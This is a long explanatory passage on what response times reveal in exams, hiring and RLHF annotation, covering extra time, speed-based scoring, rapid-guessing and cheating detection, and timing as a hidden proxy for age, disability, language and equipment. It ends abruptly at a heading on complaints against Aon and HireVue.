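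An emergency dispatcher also has to be quick because delay does harm, but once a response is fast enough, a faster one isn't necessarily better. Kane calls such tasks time-sensitive. On a real call, the recorded time depends not only on the dispatcher's ability but also on how clearly the caller speaks and how fast the software finds the address, so times from different calls are not directly comparable. Scripted calls in a simulator remove much of this variation.

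A timed multiple-choice test about dispatching would be a poor substitute, because reading speed would affect the result. *The myth that slow test-takers are worse students* (Weiner, Park and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that speed at one task rarely transfers to others. In a classic experiment, people who had learned to press one set of keys quickly were no faster than a control group on a new set of symbols.

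The first premise fails for a research mathematician, since nobody needs the proof within three hours. The other two are doubtful as well, because the time includes false starts and checking, and on hard problems the people who take longer are often the ones who succeed, as Goldhammer and colleagues found in their problem-solving tasks.

Speed is less clearly part of the skill in school algebra. Kane remarks that an examiner might suspect that a student who took two hours to solve a quadratic equation was not using algebra. Holmes suggests that instantly recognising that a problem calls for simultaneous equations is a sign of expertise. But even a generous time limit would rule out the two-hour solution, and neither argument justifies preferring a four-minute answer to a six-minute one.

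A reading-fluency test includes speed because fluency means reading both accurately and quickly. A teacher may want to know, for example, whether a child can get through a chapter without tiring. Benjamin Lovett, writing in a book edited by Margolis and Feinberg, separates target skills, which the test measures, from access skills, which people need in order to take it. If a reading disability slows someone down, that slowness is part of what a fluency test measures, and extra time would conceal it. If the person reads quickly but has trouble moving a hand to mark the answers, extra time removes an irrelevant delay. A screen reader user's time depends partly on the playback speed, so it doesn't mean the same thing as a sighted reader's time.

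Speed can be part of the skill being tested in one task of an exam but not in another. In one part of the American licensing exam for osteopathic physicians, candidates examined actors playing patients. According to Lovett, the licensing board granted no extra time with the patients because it considered working under time pressure a core competence. But candidates could request extra time to type up their findings afterwards.

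On ordinary school tests, there is usually little reason to assume that response time reflects ability. In a study summarised by Teachers College, Columbia University, students took longer on wordier questions and when they reported making more effort, so a speed bonus would have rewarded low effort. Students in the study who were eligible for free or reduced-price lunches spent less time per question.

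### What extra time does

Extra time is the most common adjustment for disabled candidates. If a time limit holds them back for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, extra time should help them more than it helps others, an expectation researchers call the interaction hypothesis. Lovett cites three systematic reviews that found gains for candidates with and without disabilities, and argues that which group gains more depends on how tight the limit is.

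Suppose a non-disabled candidate answers two questions a minute, a disabled candidate answers one, and both get them all right. On a 40-question test lasting 20 minutes, the faster candidate finishes and the slower one reaches question 20. Ten extra minutes would add nothing to the faster candidate's score and 10 marks to the slower one's. On a 100-question test with the same limit, the extra time would add 20 marks for the faster candidate and 10 for the slower one. The difference in their gains therefore depends on the length of the test as well as on the disability, so a smaller gain for disabled candidates does not prove that the original limit was fair to them.

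Experiments that compare other groups are similarly hard to interpret. In 1972 Franklin Evans and Richard Reilly gave some candidates for American law schools 35 reading questions and others 27, with 40 minutes for either version, and compared their scores on the 27 questions that both versions shared. The shorter version raised scores by about 22 points at ordinary test centres, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 100, and by about 33 points at centres serving mostly Black colleges. Evans and Reilly concluded that easing the time pressure did not help candidates at the second set of centres more. But only 230 people there took one version and 235 the other. If their scores also had a standard deviation of 100, the 11-point difference in gains has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the experiment could not rule out a sizeable difference.

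Computer logs show who actually uses extra time. *Universal by Design* (Ogut, Yin and colleagues, 2025) analysed a block of 15 questions from the 2017 eighth-grade mathematics test in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of American pupils. The normal limit was 30 minutes, but pupils with extra time could take up to 90. Of about 1,670 disabled pupils with permission for extra time, only 530 worked for more than 30 minutes. They averaged 6.57 marks out of 25, while the rest averaged 5.22. After adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, schools and the questions, Ogut and colleagues found that users of extra time were 3.5 to 4.2 percentage points more likely to answer a question correctly.

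Everyone in this comparison had permission to use extra time, so the result does not estimate the effect of granting it. Pupils who gave up after ten minutes counted as non-users, so some of the difference may reflect persistence or better preparation. The analysis did not adjust for earlier attainment or effort. Other researchers used the same year's NAEP data to compare pupils just above and below a cut-off in English proficiency and found no significant effect of extra time. Ogut and colleagues attribute that result to a small sample and to the choice of cut-off, since schools do not use English proficiency alone to decide who gets extra time.

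Researchers can also test whether scores earned with extra time predict later performance as well as standard-time scores do. Cynthia Searcy and colleagues compared 449 medical students who had taken the MCAT, the American medical admissions test, with extra time and 76,262 who had taken it in the standard time. The two groups had almost identical average scores. Yet 17.9% of the extra-time group failed the first medical licensing exam on their first attempt, compared with 6% of the standard-time group, and 32.8% failed to graduate within four years, compared with 13.9%. If extra time had only removed an obstacle, one might expect the same MCAT score to predict similar results for both groups.

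Weiner and colleagues reply that Searcy and colleagues did not know whether these students also had extra time on the licensing exam. In a survey of medical schools, over half of the students who had adjustments at their school and applied for them on the licensing exam were refused, and over a third of those refused failed the exam. If half of Searcy's extra-time group had lost their extra time and a third of those had failed, that alone would produce a failure rate of about 17% for the whole group. The survey covered different students, and some of them would have failed anyway, but refusals could still be common enough to explain much of the gap.

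Law school data show a pattern similar to the MCAT study's. Students who had taken the law admissions test with extra time earned first-year grades 0.43 standard deviations lower than other students, despite nearly equal test scores. Students who had received other adjustments did slightly better than predicted, which suggests that disability in general does not explain the gap. The gap could still come from the particular disabilities for which people receive extra time, or from losing extra time in law school. Lovett acknowledges that such studies can't separate these explanations.

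### The case for limits and the replies

The psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher and colleagues argued in a 2020 review that tests with time limits are less valid, reliable, inclusive and equitable than untimed ones. Weiner and colleagues, including Gernsbacher, apply the argument to medicine. They point out that slow students do as well on average as fast ones when everyone has time to finish, so stopping an exam before slow students finish makes them look less capable than they are. They add that affluent families can more easily get extra time because they can more often pay for a diagnosis and keep the paperwork.

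Lovett objects that a lack of correlation between speed and accuracy means only that slow, accurate people are about as common as fast, accurate ones, and does not settle whether an employer or university should prefer the fast ones. This is correct, but anyone who wants to reward speed still has to show that the job or course requires it.

The best evidence for setting a time limit concerns fluency. Nicole Woods and colleagues taught students about fictitious diseases. One group learned only the signs and symptoms, while the other also learned what caused them. The students who knew the causes diagnosed new cases better under time pressure but not without it, so the time limit revealed a difference in understanding that an untimed test missed. When the osteopathic licensing board surveyed 290 faculty members, over 93% agreed that recalling and applying knowledge "accurately and without hesitation"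 was a standard of competence critical to protecting the public. The survey supports the claim that the job requires speed, but it can't show that a written exam measures the right kind of speed.

Time pressure can also worsen the performance that examiners want to see. Weiner and colleagues cite an experiment in which senior trainee physicians all had the same amount of time, but some saw signals that they were behind schedule. Those physicians made 37% more diagnostic errors than the others. This is a reason to avoid needless pressure at work and in exams, but diagnosing well under unavoidable pressure may still be a useful skill. Weiner and colleagues accept that practical simulations of emergencies should keep their time limits. They propose removing the pressure from written tests of knowledge by giving everyone double time.

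A harder objection is that shorter times per question allow more questions in a session, which makes scores more reliable. In one set of veterinary exams, candidates had 90 seconds per question but used only 47 to 57 on average. *Identification of parameters for electronic distance examinations* suggests cutting the limit to 60 seconds, partly to give candidates less opportunity to share answers in unsupervised online exams. But even when the average is 57 seconds, many candidates may need more than 60.

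Weiner and colleagues suggest offsetting the cost with shorter questions, fewer answer options, remote supervision and adaptive tests, in which a computer chooses each question based on earlier answers. Adaptive tests can reach the same precision with about half as many questions. Where they aren't available, examiners can set fewer questions and accept more random error.

A calculation in the style of Kane's shows who benefits from cutting questions to ease a time limit. Suppose an exam has a random error of 3 percentage points, and its time limit also lowers slow candidates' scores by 2 points. Their total error is √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 points. Removing a fifth of the questions raises the random error to 3/√0.8 = 3.35 points. If it also eliminates the 2-point loss, slow candidates' scores become more accurate overall, while everyone else's become slightly less accurate.

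Shorter time limits sometimes do little damage. Duolingo's *how long should a writing task be* compares 5-minute and 20-minute writing tasks for an English test. Test takers wrote only twice as much in the longer task, and the two sets of scores were about equally reliable and agreed about equally well with other English tests. Duolingo has a commercial interest in short tests, but the result is plausible because a few paragraphs can reveal much about someone's English. Holmes reports that marks for a 45-minute GCSE literature essay stopped rising at around 700 words, so more writing time beyond that point may add few marks.

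A common time limit is also meant to make scores comparable, but it leaves less time for answering if a candidate needs ten minutes to get access to the questions. Doubling the time for everyone would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a few candidates need more than double. It would also be hard to reconcile with a test that is partly meant to measure speed.

### How scoring rules change strategy

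Candidates who understand a scoring rule will adapt to it. With five options per question, guessing at random on ten unread questions earns an average of two marks if wrong answers are not penalized, and zero if each one loses a quarter of a mark. The American law admissions test did not penalize wrong answers in 1949, yet on two of its ten sections fewer than half of the candidates reached the last question. Brent Bridgeman, in Margolis and Feinberg, infers that those who did not finish either did not know how to exploit the rule or thought random guessing improper. Today the College Board, which runs the SAT, advises candidates to skip hard questions, return to them later and answer everything before time runs out.

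Rules that combine speed and accuracy affect each answer, not just the last few. Consider a question with two options and a limit of 20 seconds. A candidate has a 60% chance of being right after 2 seconds, 90% after 10 and 95% after 15. Under a simple speed bonus, a correct answer earns one point for every second left. Under a bonus with a penalty, a wrong answer also loses one point for every second left. The expected scores are:

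| Time of answer | One mark if correct | Speed bonus | Speed bonus with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.60 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 seconds | 0.90 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 15 seconds | 0.95 | 4.75 | 4.5 |

The best of these three times is 15 seconds if only accuracy counts, 2 seconds with the simple bonus and 10 seconds with the penalty. The same person could look careful or reckless depending on the rule. The simple bonus is a particularly bad way to measure knowledge because it gives the highest average score to hasty answers with a 40% chance of error. With the penalty, a blind guess scores zero on average, however fast it is.

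Unlike an ordinary time limit, an explicit scoring rule specifies how many seconds accuracy is worth, so candidates don't have to decide for themselves how cautious to be. They may still differ in their tolerance for risk, since a mistake after 2 seconds loses 18 points and a mistake after 15 seconds loses only 5. The rule's weighting of speed against accuracy also has to match the intended use, as when a typing test counts each error as the time needed to correct it.

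## Timing as evidence of effort, guessing and prior knowledge of the questions

An examiner who gives no credit for speed can still use response times to decide which answers to count, because a guess, even a correct one, is poor evidence of what a candidate knows.

### Rapid guessing

A rapid guess is an answer that comes too soon for the person to have read the question and worked it out. Time pressure causes most rapid guesses on exams with serious consequences, but on low-stakes tests, whose results don't affect the people who take them, rapid guesses can come at any point in the test. Steven Wise and Megan Kuhfeld, writing in Margolis and Feinberg, describe a pupil who switched repeatedly between working out answers and guessing during one mathematics test.

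Response-time effort is the share of a person's answers that took longer than a threshold. If 6 of 40 answers were faster than the threshold, the person's response-time effort is 34/40 = 0.85. Researchers commonly treat anyone below 0.90 as disengaged, so they might drop this person from the results, or drop only the six fast answers as guesses. Suppose the person got one of those six right and 24 of the other 34. Dropping the six would raise the score from 25 out of 40 (63%) to 24 out of 34 (71%).

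Wise and Kuhfeld's evidence that very fast answers are guesses comes from MAP Growth, a computer-based test for American schools. They examined over 200,000 responses to one reading question. Pupils who answered in less than 9.48 seconds were right about 28% of the time. Accuracy was 42% for answers between 9.48 and 20 seconds, and stayed between 35% and 50% for all longer times. High-achieving pupils did better than low-achieving ones among the slower answers, as expected, but achievement made little difference among the fastest.

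The pupils' choice of options also supports this. On 15 questions with four options each, pupils who took their time mostly chose the correct one. Those who guessed rapidly chose option B 30–40% of the time whether or not it was correct, and option D only 10–20% of the time even when it was, so their success depended largely on the position of the correct answer.

### Choosing a threshold

Rios and Deng, in *Does the choice of response time threshold procedure substantially affect inferences*, group the methods for setting a threshold by whether they use no data, response times alone, or times together with accuracy. Common versions include:

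| Method | Threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The same number of seconds for every question | Ignores differences in length and difficulty |
| Visual | The dip between a cluster of very fast answers and the rest | Many questions show no clear dip |
| Percentage | 10% or 20% of the average time on the question | The percentage is arbitrary |
| Accuracy-based | The longest time at which people answering that fast or faster score no better than chance | More complicated to apply |

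The choice of percentage can matter a good deal. Wise and Kuhfeld's 9.48-second threshold was 10% of the average time on the question, so a 20% rule would have set it at about 19 seconds and discarded many answers that were about as accurate as slower ones. Their version of the rule avoids this by capping the threshold at 10 seconds.

*Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (2026) calls misclassification inevitable with any response-time threshold, because the response times of engaged and disengaged people overlap. A low threshold misses some guesses, and a high one discards some real attempts.

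### How filtering changes group averages

University data show how large the effect of filtering can be. In *The Impact of Time of Day on Engagement and Performance*, Henriques, Leventhal and colleagues analysed the results of 1,397 first-year students on an online test of ethical reasoning. The test had 50 questions with eight options each, and students knew their results would not affect their grades. Four researchers set a time threshold for each question by looking at the distribution of times, the accuracy of fast answers and several percentages of the average time. They then removed students with low response-time effort, using a cutoff of 0.90.

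| Starting time | Students | Average before filtering | Average after filtering | Students removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 284 | 30.05 | 32.29 | 11.6% |
| Afternoon | 653 | 30.28 | 32.53 | 11.6% |
| Evening | 321 | 29.02 | 31.52 | 14.3% |
| Night | 139 | 28.65 | 30.83 | 13.7% |

Across the four groups, filtering removed 174 students and raised the average score from 29.8 to 32.1. The removed students must therefore have averaged about 13.6, roughly twice the 6.25 that random guessing would earn. Students who started in the morning or afternoon scored about one mark higher than the others both before and after filtering, so rapid guessing doesn't explain that difference. The students chose their own starting times, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

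The higher average is a better estimate of what the students know if those who guessed were as able as the rest. If weaker students are more likely to give up, removing them overstates the whole group's ability. Wise and Kuhfeld report that studies disagree about whether low achievers guess more often. The removed students' low scores don't show whether they were less able, since guessing lowers anyone's score.

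Dropping only the rapid guesses keeps every student in the results, but the remaining answers may no longer cover the subject as the test's designers intended. This is because people guess more on some kinds of question than others, especially those with a lot of reading.

Whether to filter out rapid guesses also depends on the purpose of the test. Wise and Kuhfeld suggest that a licensing exam can reasonably count them, because making an effort is the candidate's responsibility. A survey of what a country's pupils know should generally exclude such guesses.

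### Experts, fast readers and slow guessers

A person who knows a fact well may answer at once. Wise and Kuhfeld accept that a response-time threshold would misclassify this answer as a guess, and advise test designers to check which questions people could answer from memory. Accuracy helps to distinguish knowledge from guessing. If each question has four options, the chance of guessing five in a row correctly is about 1 in 1,000, so five fast, correct answers in a row are unlikely to be guesswork.

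The risk for the fast reader depends on the threshold. Suppose a typical candidate has a median time of 40 seconds per question and a fast reader has a median of 20, with the same random variation as in the earlier example of van der Linden's model. With a threshold of 8 seconds, about 3% of the fast reader's answers would count as rapid guesses, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the typical candidate's. A threshold of 4 seconds would reduce the fast reader's figure to below 0.1% too. But for someone with a median of 10 seconds, a third of answers would count as guesses at the 8-second threshold, and that person would probably fall below the 0.90 cutoff.

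Slow guesses cause the opposite error. A person who thinks for 90 seconds before giving up and guessing has made an effort, but the answer may be no better evidence of their knowledge than a rapid guess. Even someone who daydreamed before every guess would have a perfect response-time effort of 1. A high value therefore shows only that a person did not rush, so a low value is more informative.

### Detecting prior knowledge of the questions

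Fast answers that are nearly all correct raise a different suspicion, that the candidate had seen the questions beforehand. The most useful check is to compare performance on questions that may have leaked with performance on questions that cannot have, such as newly written ones. Suppose a candidate takes 50 seconds per question and gets 60% right on the new questions, but takes 15 seconds and gets 95% right on the old ones. This difference suggests prior knowledge, because a fast reader would be quick on both sets and an expert would be quick and accurate on both.

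In another chapter of Margolis and Feinberg, Seo Young Lee and James Wollack describe a statistical model that automates this comparison. It divides candidates into two groups and allows the suspect questions to be easier and quicker for one group than for the other. The examiner has to specify some questions that are the same for both groups.

Lee and Wollack tried the model on data from a 170-question professional exam. The organisation running the exam had already flagged 21 of the candidates in the data for suspected fraud. In one test, Lee and Wollack mixed these 21 with 189 randomly chosen others and repeated the analysis with different random choices. On average, the model identified 46% of the flagged candidates and wrongly identified 6.8% of the rest. When they used only 84 others, so that flagged candidates made up a fifth of the sample, the same version of the model identified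 none of the flagged candidates.

These error rates would be a serious problem in a large exam where cheating is rare. Suppose 10,000 people take an exam and 1% of them have seen the questions. At the rates from the first test:

- the model catches 46 of the 100 people who had seen the questions
- it also flags 673 of the 9,900 who had not
- only 46 of the 719 people flagged, or 6%, had seen the questions

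In Lee and Wollack's sample, where one candidate in ten was on the organisation's list, 39% of the model's flags were correct on average. The figure in the example is lower only because cheating is rarer there. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.5%.

Response times alone may be even weaker evidence. An earlier analysis flagged 95 candidates for answering much faster than expected, and only six of them were on the organisation's list. That list is not a perfect record of who cheated, so some of the other 89 may have cheated. But Lee and Wollack recommend investigating each person further before concluding that anyone did.

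### Pauses in live interviews

In a live video interview, the interviewer may suspect that a candidate who pauses before each answer is waiting for an AI system to supply it. Using one could cause such pauses, because the candidate has to pass on the question, wait for a reply and read it. But people also pause to think, and a poor connection delays everything they say.

AI help does not necessarily cause a long pause either. Artificial Analysis recorded one service generating 1,647 tokens per second, a speed at which a 150-token answer takes about a tenth of a second. If software transcribes the question automatically, the candidate may be able to start reading the answer almost as soon as the interviewer stops speaking. An interviewer who looks for long pauses could miss this candidate and suspect an honest one who answers more slowly.

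To estimate how strongly a pause suggests that a candidate had help, researchers would need to compare how often candidates paused with and without help, in interviews where they knew who had it. The exam studies above do not provide these rates. They also rely on many people answering the same written question, whereas an interviewer may have only one candidate, a few questions and no record of how long honest people take to answer.

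A pattern of pauses might be more informative than a single one. People usually need longer to think about hard questions, so it would be odd for a candidate to pause just as long before a question about their last job as before a difficult technical problem. But a lagging connection could produce the same pattern. When error rates are unknown, a pause may justify asking the candidate to explain or adapt the answer, but it is not a sound reason to reject them.

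### Fast annotators

AI developers pay people to label data and to compare pairs of answers from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Careless comparisons can therefore affect how the language model behaves. Removing the fastest annotators relies on the same reasoning as detecting rapid guessing on tests, that very fast responses suggest little effort, but annotation tasks often have no correct answer to check the responses against.

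Speed may also be related to the judgment itself. Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, timed people with relevant education as they rated AI answers to questions about climate change. High ratings took less time than low ones, partly because raters had to specify what was wrong when they gave a 1 or 2 out of 5. But even among scores of 3 to 5, which required no explanation, higher ratings were quicker.

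A filter that removed fast ratings would therefore tend to remove favourable ones. Suppose 60 ratings are 5s and 40 are 2s, for an average of 3.8. If a researcher discards the 20 fastest and 18 of them are 5s, the average falls to about 3.6, even if every rater was careful.

Researchers can look for carelessness in other ways. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study that excluded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. When ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, so inconsistency is a poor guide to carelessness when people have no strong preference.

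The choice of whose answers to discard can change a study's conclusions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They filtered annotators by consistency rather than speed.

### Decision time as a sign of preference strength

An annotator who chooses quickly may be careless or may have a strong preference. Some researchers infer stronger preferences from faster responses, so they would give extra weight to some answers that a speed filter discards.

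Researchers usually train reward models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to people's choices alone. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds response times by using a diffusion model in which the drift rate is the difference in value between two answers, so a strong preference produces fast, consistent choices. Without the times, the diffusion model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Response times are most useful when annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators mildly prefer answer A, with a drift rate of 0.5 towards it, and 30% strongly prefer answer B, with a drift rate of 2 towards it. Everyone has a boundary separation of 2. Annotators then choose A about 52% of the time, but the average drift rate is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25, which favours B. The times add information about strength of preference that is missing from the choices, because the second group takes 0.48 seconds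 on average to decide and the first takes 0.92.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to recover that average. They count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and take the mean. They prove that the estimate approaches the true average as the data grow, even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice.

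The proof assumes that everyone has the same response caution. If the people who strongly prefer B had a boundary separation of 4, they would take about 1 second to decide, slightly longer than the people who mildly prefer A. An analyst who assumed equal caution would then underestimate how strongly they prefer B. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time.

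They also tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared the method's estimate of how people weigh money against delay with the average of separate estimates for each person. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with that average, where 1 means the same direction. The estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993–0.994. The improvement is small, and comparing two sums of money requires far less reading than comparing two AI answers.

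Results for AI answers are less encouraging. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) developed a method that ranks comparisons by speed within groups, such as the comparisons made by a single annotator, so that a generally slow person doesn't appear to have weak preferences. In simulations based on the diffusion model, it predicted 77.7% of choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for a model that ignored times. When they ranked all the simulated annotators together despite their different speeds, accuracy fell to 69.9%, lower than for the model that ignored times.

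Kaufmann and colleagues then tried the method on MultiPref, a set of real comparisons of AI answers by 227 annotators. Response time was not a useful sign of preference strength, even though they compared each annotator's times only with one another. They suggest that the recorded times were too long because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it.

Variation in reading time could obscure the signal even in a simpler task. Reading two 300-word answers at 240 words per minute takes two and a half minutes. If that time varies by just 1%, the variation is 1.5 seconds, more than three times the difference in decision time between the strong and mild preferences in the example.

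Agreement between annotators worked better than response time. When Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement instead, their model was 3 percentage points more accurate on a separate benchmark for reward models than the model trained on choices alone. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same pair (MultiPref used four), whereas a computer can record response times at almost no extra cost.

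## What timing reveals about age, disability, language and equipment

Hiring software can exclude older or disabled applicants even if nobody enters their age or disability. *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate* (Kornilov, 2025) contrasts this with iTutorGroup's software, which automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The company settled with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for $365,000 in 2023. Its rule referred to age directly, so it was easy to identify. A rule that rewards fast answers doesn't mention age, but it can have a similar effect if older applicants answer more slowly.

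### How a speed bonus becomes a hidden proxy

An employer might score a test like this:

score = accuracy + 0.5 × speed

Suppose that accuracy and speed are independent, and that each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among most applicants. A second group is just as accurate, but averages half a standard deviation slower because of a condition that affects hand movements. Then:

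- the second group's average score is lower by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- the standard deviation of the score within each group is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118
- a cutoff that passes 20% of the first group is 0.84 standard deviations above that group's average, at a score of 0.94
- the same cutoff is (0.94 + 0.25)/1.118 = 1.07 standard deviations above the second group's average, so only about 14% of them pass

Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, 200 of the first and 143 of the second get through, a ratio of 0.72. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign that a selection method may be discriminatory. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is:

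| First group passing | Second group passing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 14% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 3% | 0.62 |

The same test therefore satisfies the four-fifths rule when half of the first group pass and breaks it when a fifth do. The difference in average scores is only 0.22 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small. But the psychologists Paul Sackett and Jill Ellingson pointed out in 1997 that even a difference of 0.2 can break the rule at many common selection rates. Their remark appears in the American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), filed with the Federal Trade Commission against the testing company Aon.

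A machine-learning system can learn to reward speed without anyone choosing how much weight to give it. If it is trained on current employees' test results and performance ratings, and the faster employees tend to have better ratings, it may score faster applicants higher. If few of those employees have a motor disability, the system has little data from which to learn that speed predicts performance differently for people who do. Removing the speed measurement may not help, because a score that counts how many questions someone finished still depends on speed.

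### What questionnaire timestamps carry

The example assumes a difference of half a standard deviation, which research on questionnaires suggests is realistic. *Digital questionnaire response time (DQRT)* (Teckentrup, Rosická et al., 2025) tested whether the time people take to answer ordinary survey questions can measure their cognitive processing speed. In the study, 2,977 volunteers answered questions about health and lifestyle in a smartphone app, which recorded the time of each answer to the nearest second. They averaged 4.4 seconds per question, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds between people.

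The volunteers also played a game in which they tapped stars on the screen as fast as they could, alternating between numbers and letters in order. This is a version of the Trail Making Test, which psychologists use to measure processing speed and the ability to switch between tasks. Teckentrup and colleagues used two-thirds of the sample to find which rule for discarding very long times gave the strongest relationship with the game, then checked the result on the other third.

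In the first part of the sample, people's average time per question correlated at 0.33 with their time on the game, and the second part confirmed the result. Average time per question correlated less strongly with working memory and almost not at all with a measure of planning. About 22 questions were enough to produce a stable correlation with time on the game. People who completed two sets of questionnaires on the same day had similar average times on both, with a reliability of 0.85.

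Those results support using the times as a rough measure of processing speed. But the times correlated at 0.26 with age, nearly as strongly as with the game. Squaring the correlations shows that the times shared 11% of their variation with the game and 7% with age. People with less education or lower socioeconomic status also answered more slowly.

If response times change linearly with age, people 28 years apart differ by half a standard deviation on average. An employer who used such times in the scoring formula above, with a cutoff that passes 20% of 30-year-olds, would pass about 14% of equally accurate 58-year-olds.

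After adjusting for age and gender, Teckentrup and colleagues also found that people who responded more slowly reported more depression, hearing difficulty and memory problems, and were more likely to have diabetes. These relationships were weak, and only the one with memory problems appeared again when they used response times from a second set of questionnaires, which 991 of the volunteers had completed. They cite a study of people aged 50 and over in which survey response times predicted cognitive impairment up to 6.5 years later. An employer who stores timestamps may therefore hold weak evidence about applicants' health without having asked about it.

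How long people spend on a question can be a clue to their answer. People with more hearing difficulty took especially long over the questions about hearing, and lonelier people took especially long over those about loneliness. But people with small social networks answered questions about their friends and relatives more quickly, perhaps because they had fewer people to think about.

Teckentrup and colleagues advise researchers to control for gender, education, socioeconomic status, device and time of day. An employer who followed this advice would have to collect some of the personal information that a fair selection process is supposed to ignore. *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* describes a study that already uses the measure in research, tracking the processing speed of 179 people by timing their answers to 11 short questions at each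 session.

### Language and neurodiversity

The app study included only people whose first language was English, so it did not show that the times measure processing speed in anyone else. Someone reading in a second language who needed an extra 0.6 seconds per question would appear half a standard deviation slower, whatever their processing speed. Teckentrup and colleagues list language proficiency, dyslexia, motor skill and attention disorders among the influences they did not measure.

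Researchers can look for such influences by comparing groups question by question. Test makers have long used differential item functioning, which checks whether people from one group do worse on a particular question than people of equal overall ability from another group. Zumbo and colleagues describe how Kadriye Ercikan, Hongwen Guo and Qiwei He extended this method to response times in 2020 to compare pupils who were still learning English with other pupils, and called it differential response time.

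For example, language learners and other pupils with the same mathematics score might both average 40 seconds on an equation, but on a word problem the language learners might average 70 seconds and the others 50. The extra 20 seconds would probably come from reading, which an average across both questions would not show.

The result depends on how the analyst matches the pupils. If language learners take 20% longer on every question, a difference will appear throughout the test when pupils are matched on ability alone, but not when they are also matched on overall speed. The time limit may still affect the language learners more in either case. Zumbo and colleagues also question whether response times are similar enough to test scores for the method to apply to them. Ercikan and colleagues acknowledged that they needed more information about how pupils moved through the questions.

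Average response times can miss the effects of disability altogether. Zumbo and colleagues cite research in which people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) were "consistently inconsistent", responding sometimes too early and sometimes too late. In the earlier example, an 8-second threshold for rapid guessing misclassified almost none of the typical candidate's answers. It would misclassify about 2% of answers from someone with the same 40-second median but more variable times (a standard deviation of log time of 0.8 instead of 0.5).

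Other conditions affect response times differently. People with dyslexia take longer to read, particularly when a sentence is ambiguous, so the size of their disadvantage depends partly on how well the questions are written. Zumbo and colleagues criticise studies that divide people only into disabled and non-disabled groups. Suppose a test passes 20% of non-disabled applicants, 20% of 80 applicants whose disabilities don't affect their speed, and 5% of 20 applicants with a motor disability. The pass rate for all 100 disabled applicants is 17%, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though those with a motor disability pass at a quarter of the rate of non-disabled applicants.

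### Devices, connections and time of day

After adjusting for age and gender, Teckentrup and colleagues found that people with iPhones answered the first set of questionnaires slightly faster than people with Android phones. The difference did not appear in the second set or in the star-tapping game, so it is weak evidence that one kind of phone gives its users an advantage. It may have been due to chance or to something specific to the first questionnaires. But the volunteers used their own phones, and other research cited in the paper has found that screen size affects scores on digital cognitive tests.

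Response times may differ more between morning and evening than between the groups in the hiring example. Among 84 people who answered short questionnaires twice a day, responses were faster in the evening by 0.56, apparently in standard deviations. The morning questionnaire had three extra questions about sleep and appetite, which may account for some of the difference.

A slow connection can make an applicant appear slower, just as slow hands can. If a server starts the clock when it sends a question and stops it when the answer arrives, the measured time includes the network delay in both directions. If applicants' response times per question have a standard deviation of 4 seconds, a connection that adds 2 seconds per question makes someone appear half a standard deviation slower. Test developers can avoid most of this error by running the clock on the applicant's device and starting it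 once the question has fully appeared. That would not correct for a small screen or an unresponsive keyboard.

### Pauses and speaking rate

Speaking rate is the number of words per minute including pauses, while articulation rate excludes the pauses. Someone who says 100 words in a minute, with 20 seconds of silence, has a speaking rate of 100 and an articulation rate of 150. Someone who speaks more slowly but without pausing may have a rate of 100 on both measures. A test that scores fluency only by speaking rate gives both people the same fluency score.

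Fluency may be part of what a language test is meant to measure. A learner who has to search for every word will struggle in conversation, and frequent pauses in the middle of phrases are a reasonable sign of that difficulty. But a stutter can cause the same pauses. A person who stutters may know which word comes next and be unable to start saying it, so the pauses can lead to an underestimate of what that person knows.

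In a job interview, a pause has still more possible meanings, and fluency usually isn't what the employer needs to measure. An accountant interviewed in a second language may speak slowly but do the accounts well. A deaf applicant may have to wait for an interpreter or finish reading captions before answering. If the interpreter finishes 3 seconds after the recorded question ends, software that times responses from the end of the recording will count a 3-second hesitation before the applicant has had any time to think. An employer hiring a live sports commentator, however, could defend measuring speaking rate.

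Transcription errors can also affect these measures. If someone says 150 words in a minute and an automatic transcript omits 30 of them, software that counts words from the transcript will calculate a speaking rate of 120 words per minute. Groups whose speech the software transcribes less completely will appear to speak more slowly than they do.

### The complaints against Aon and HireVue

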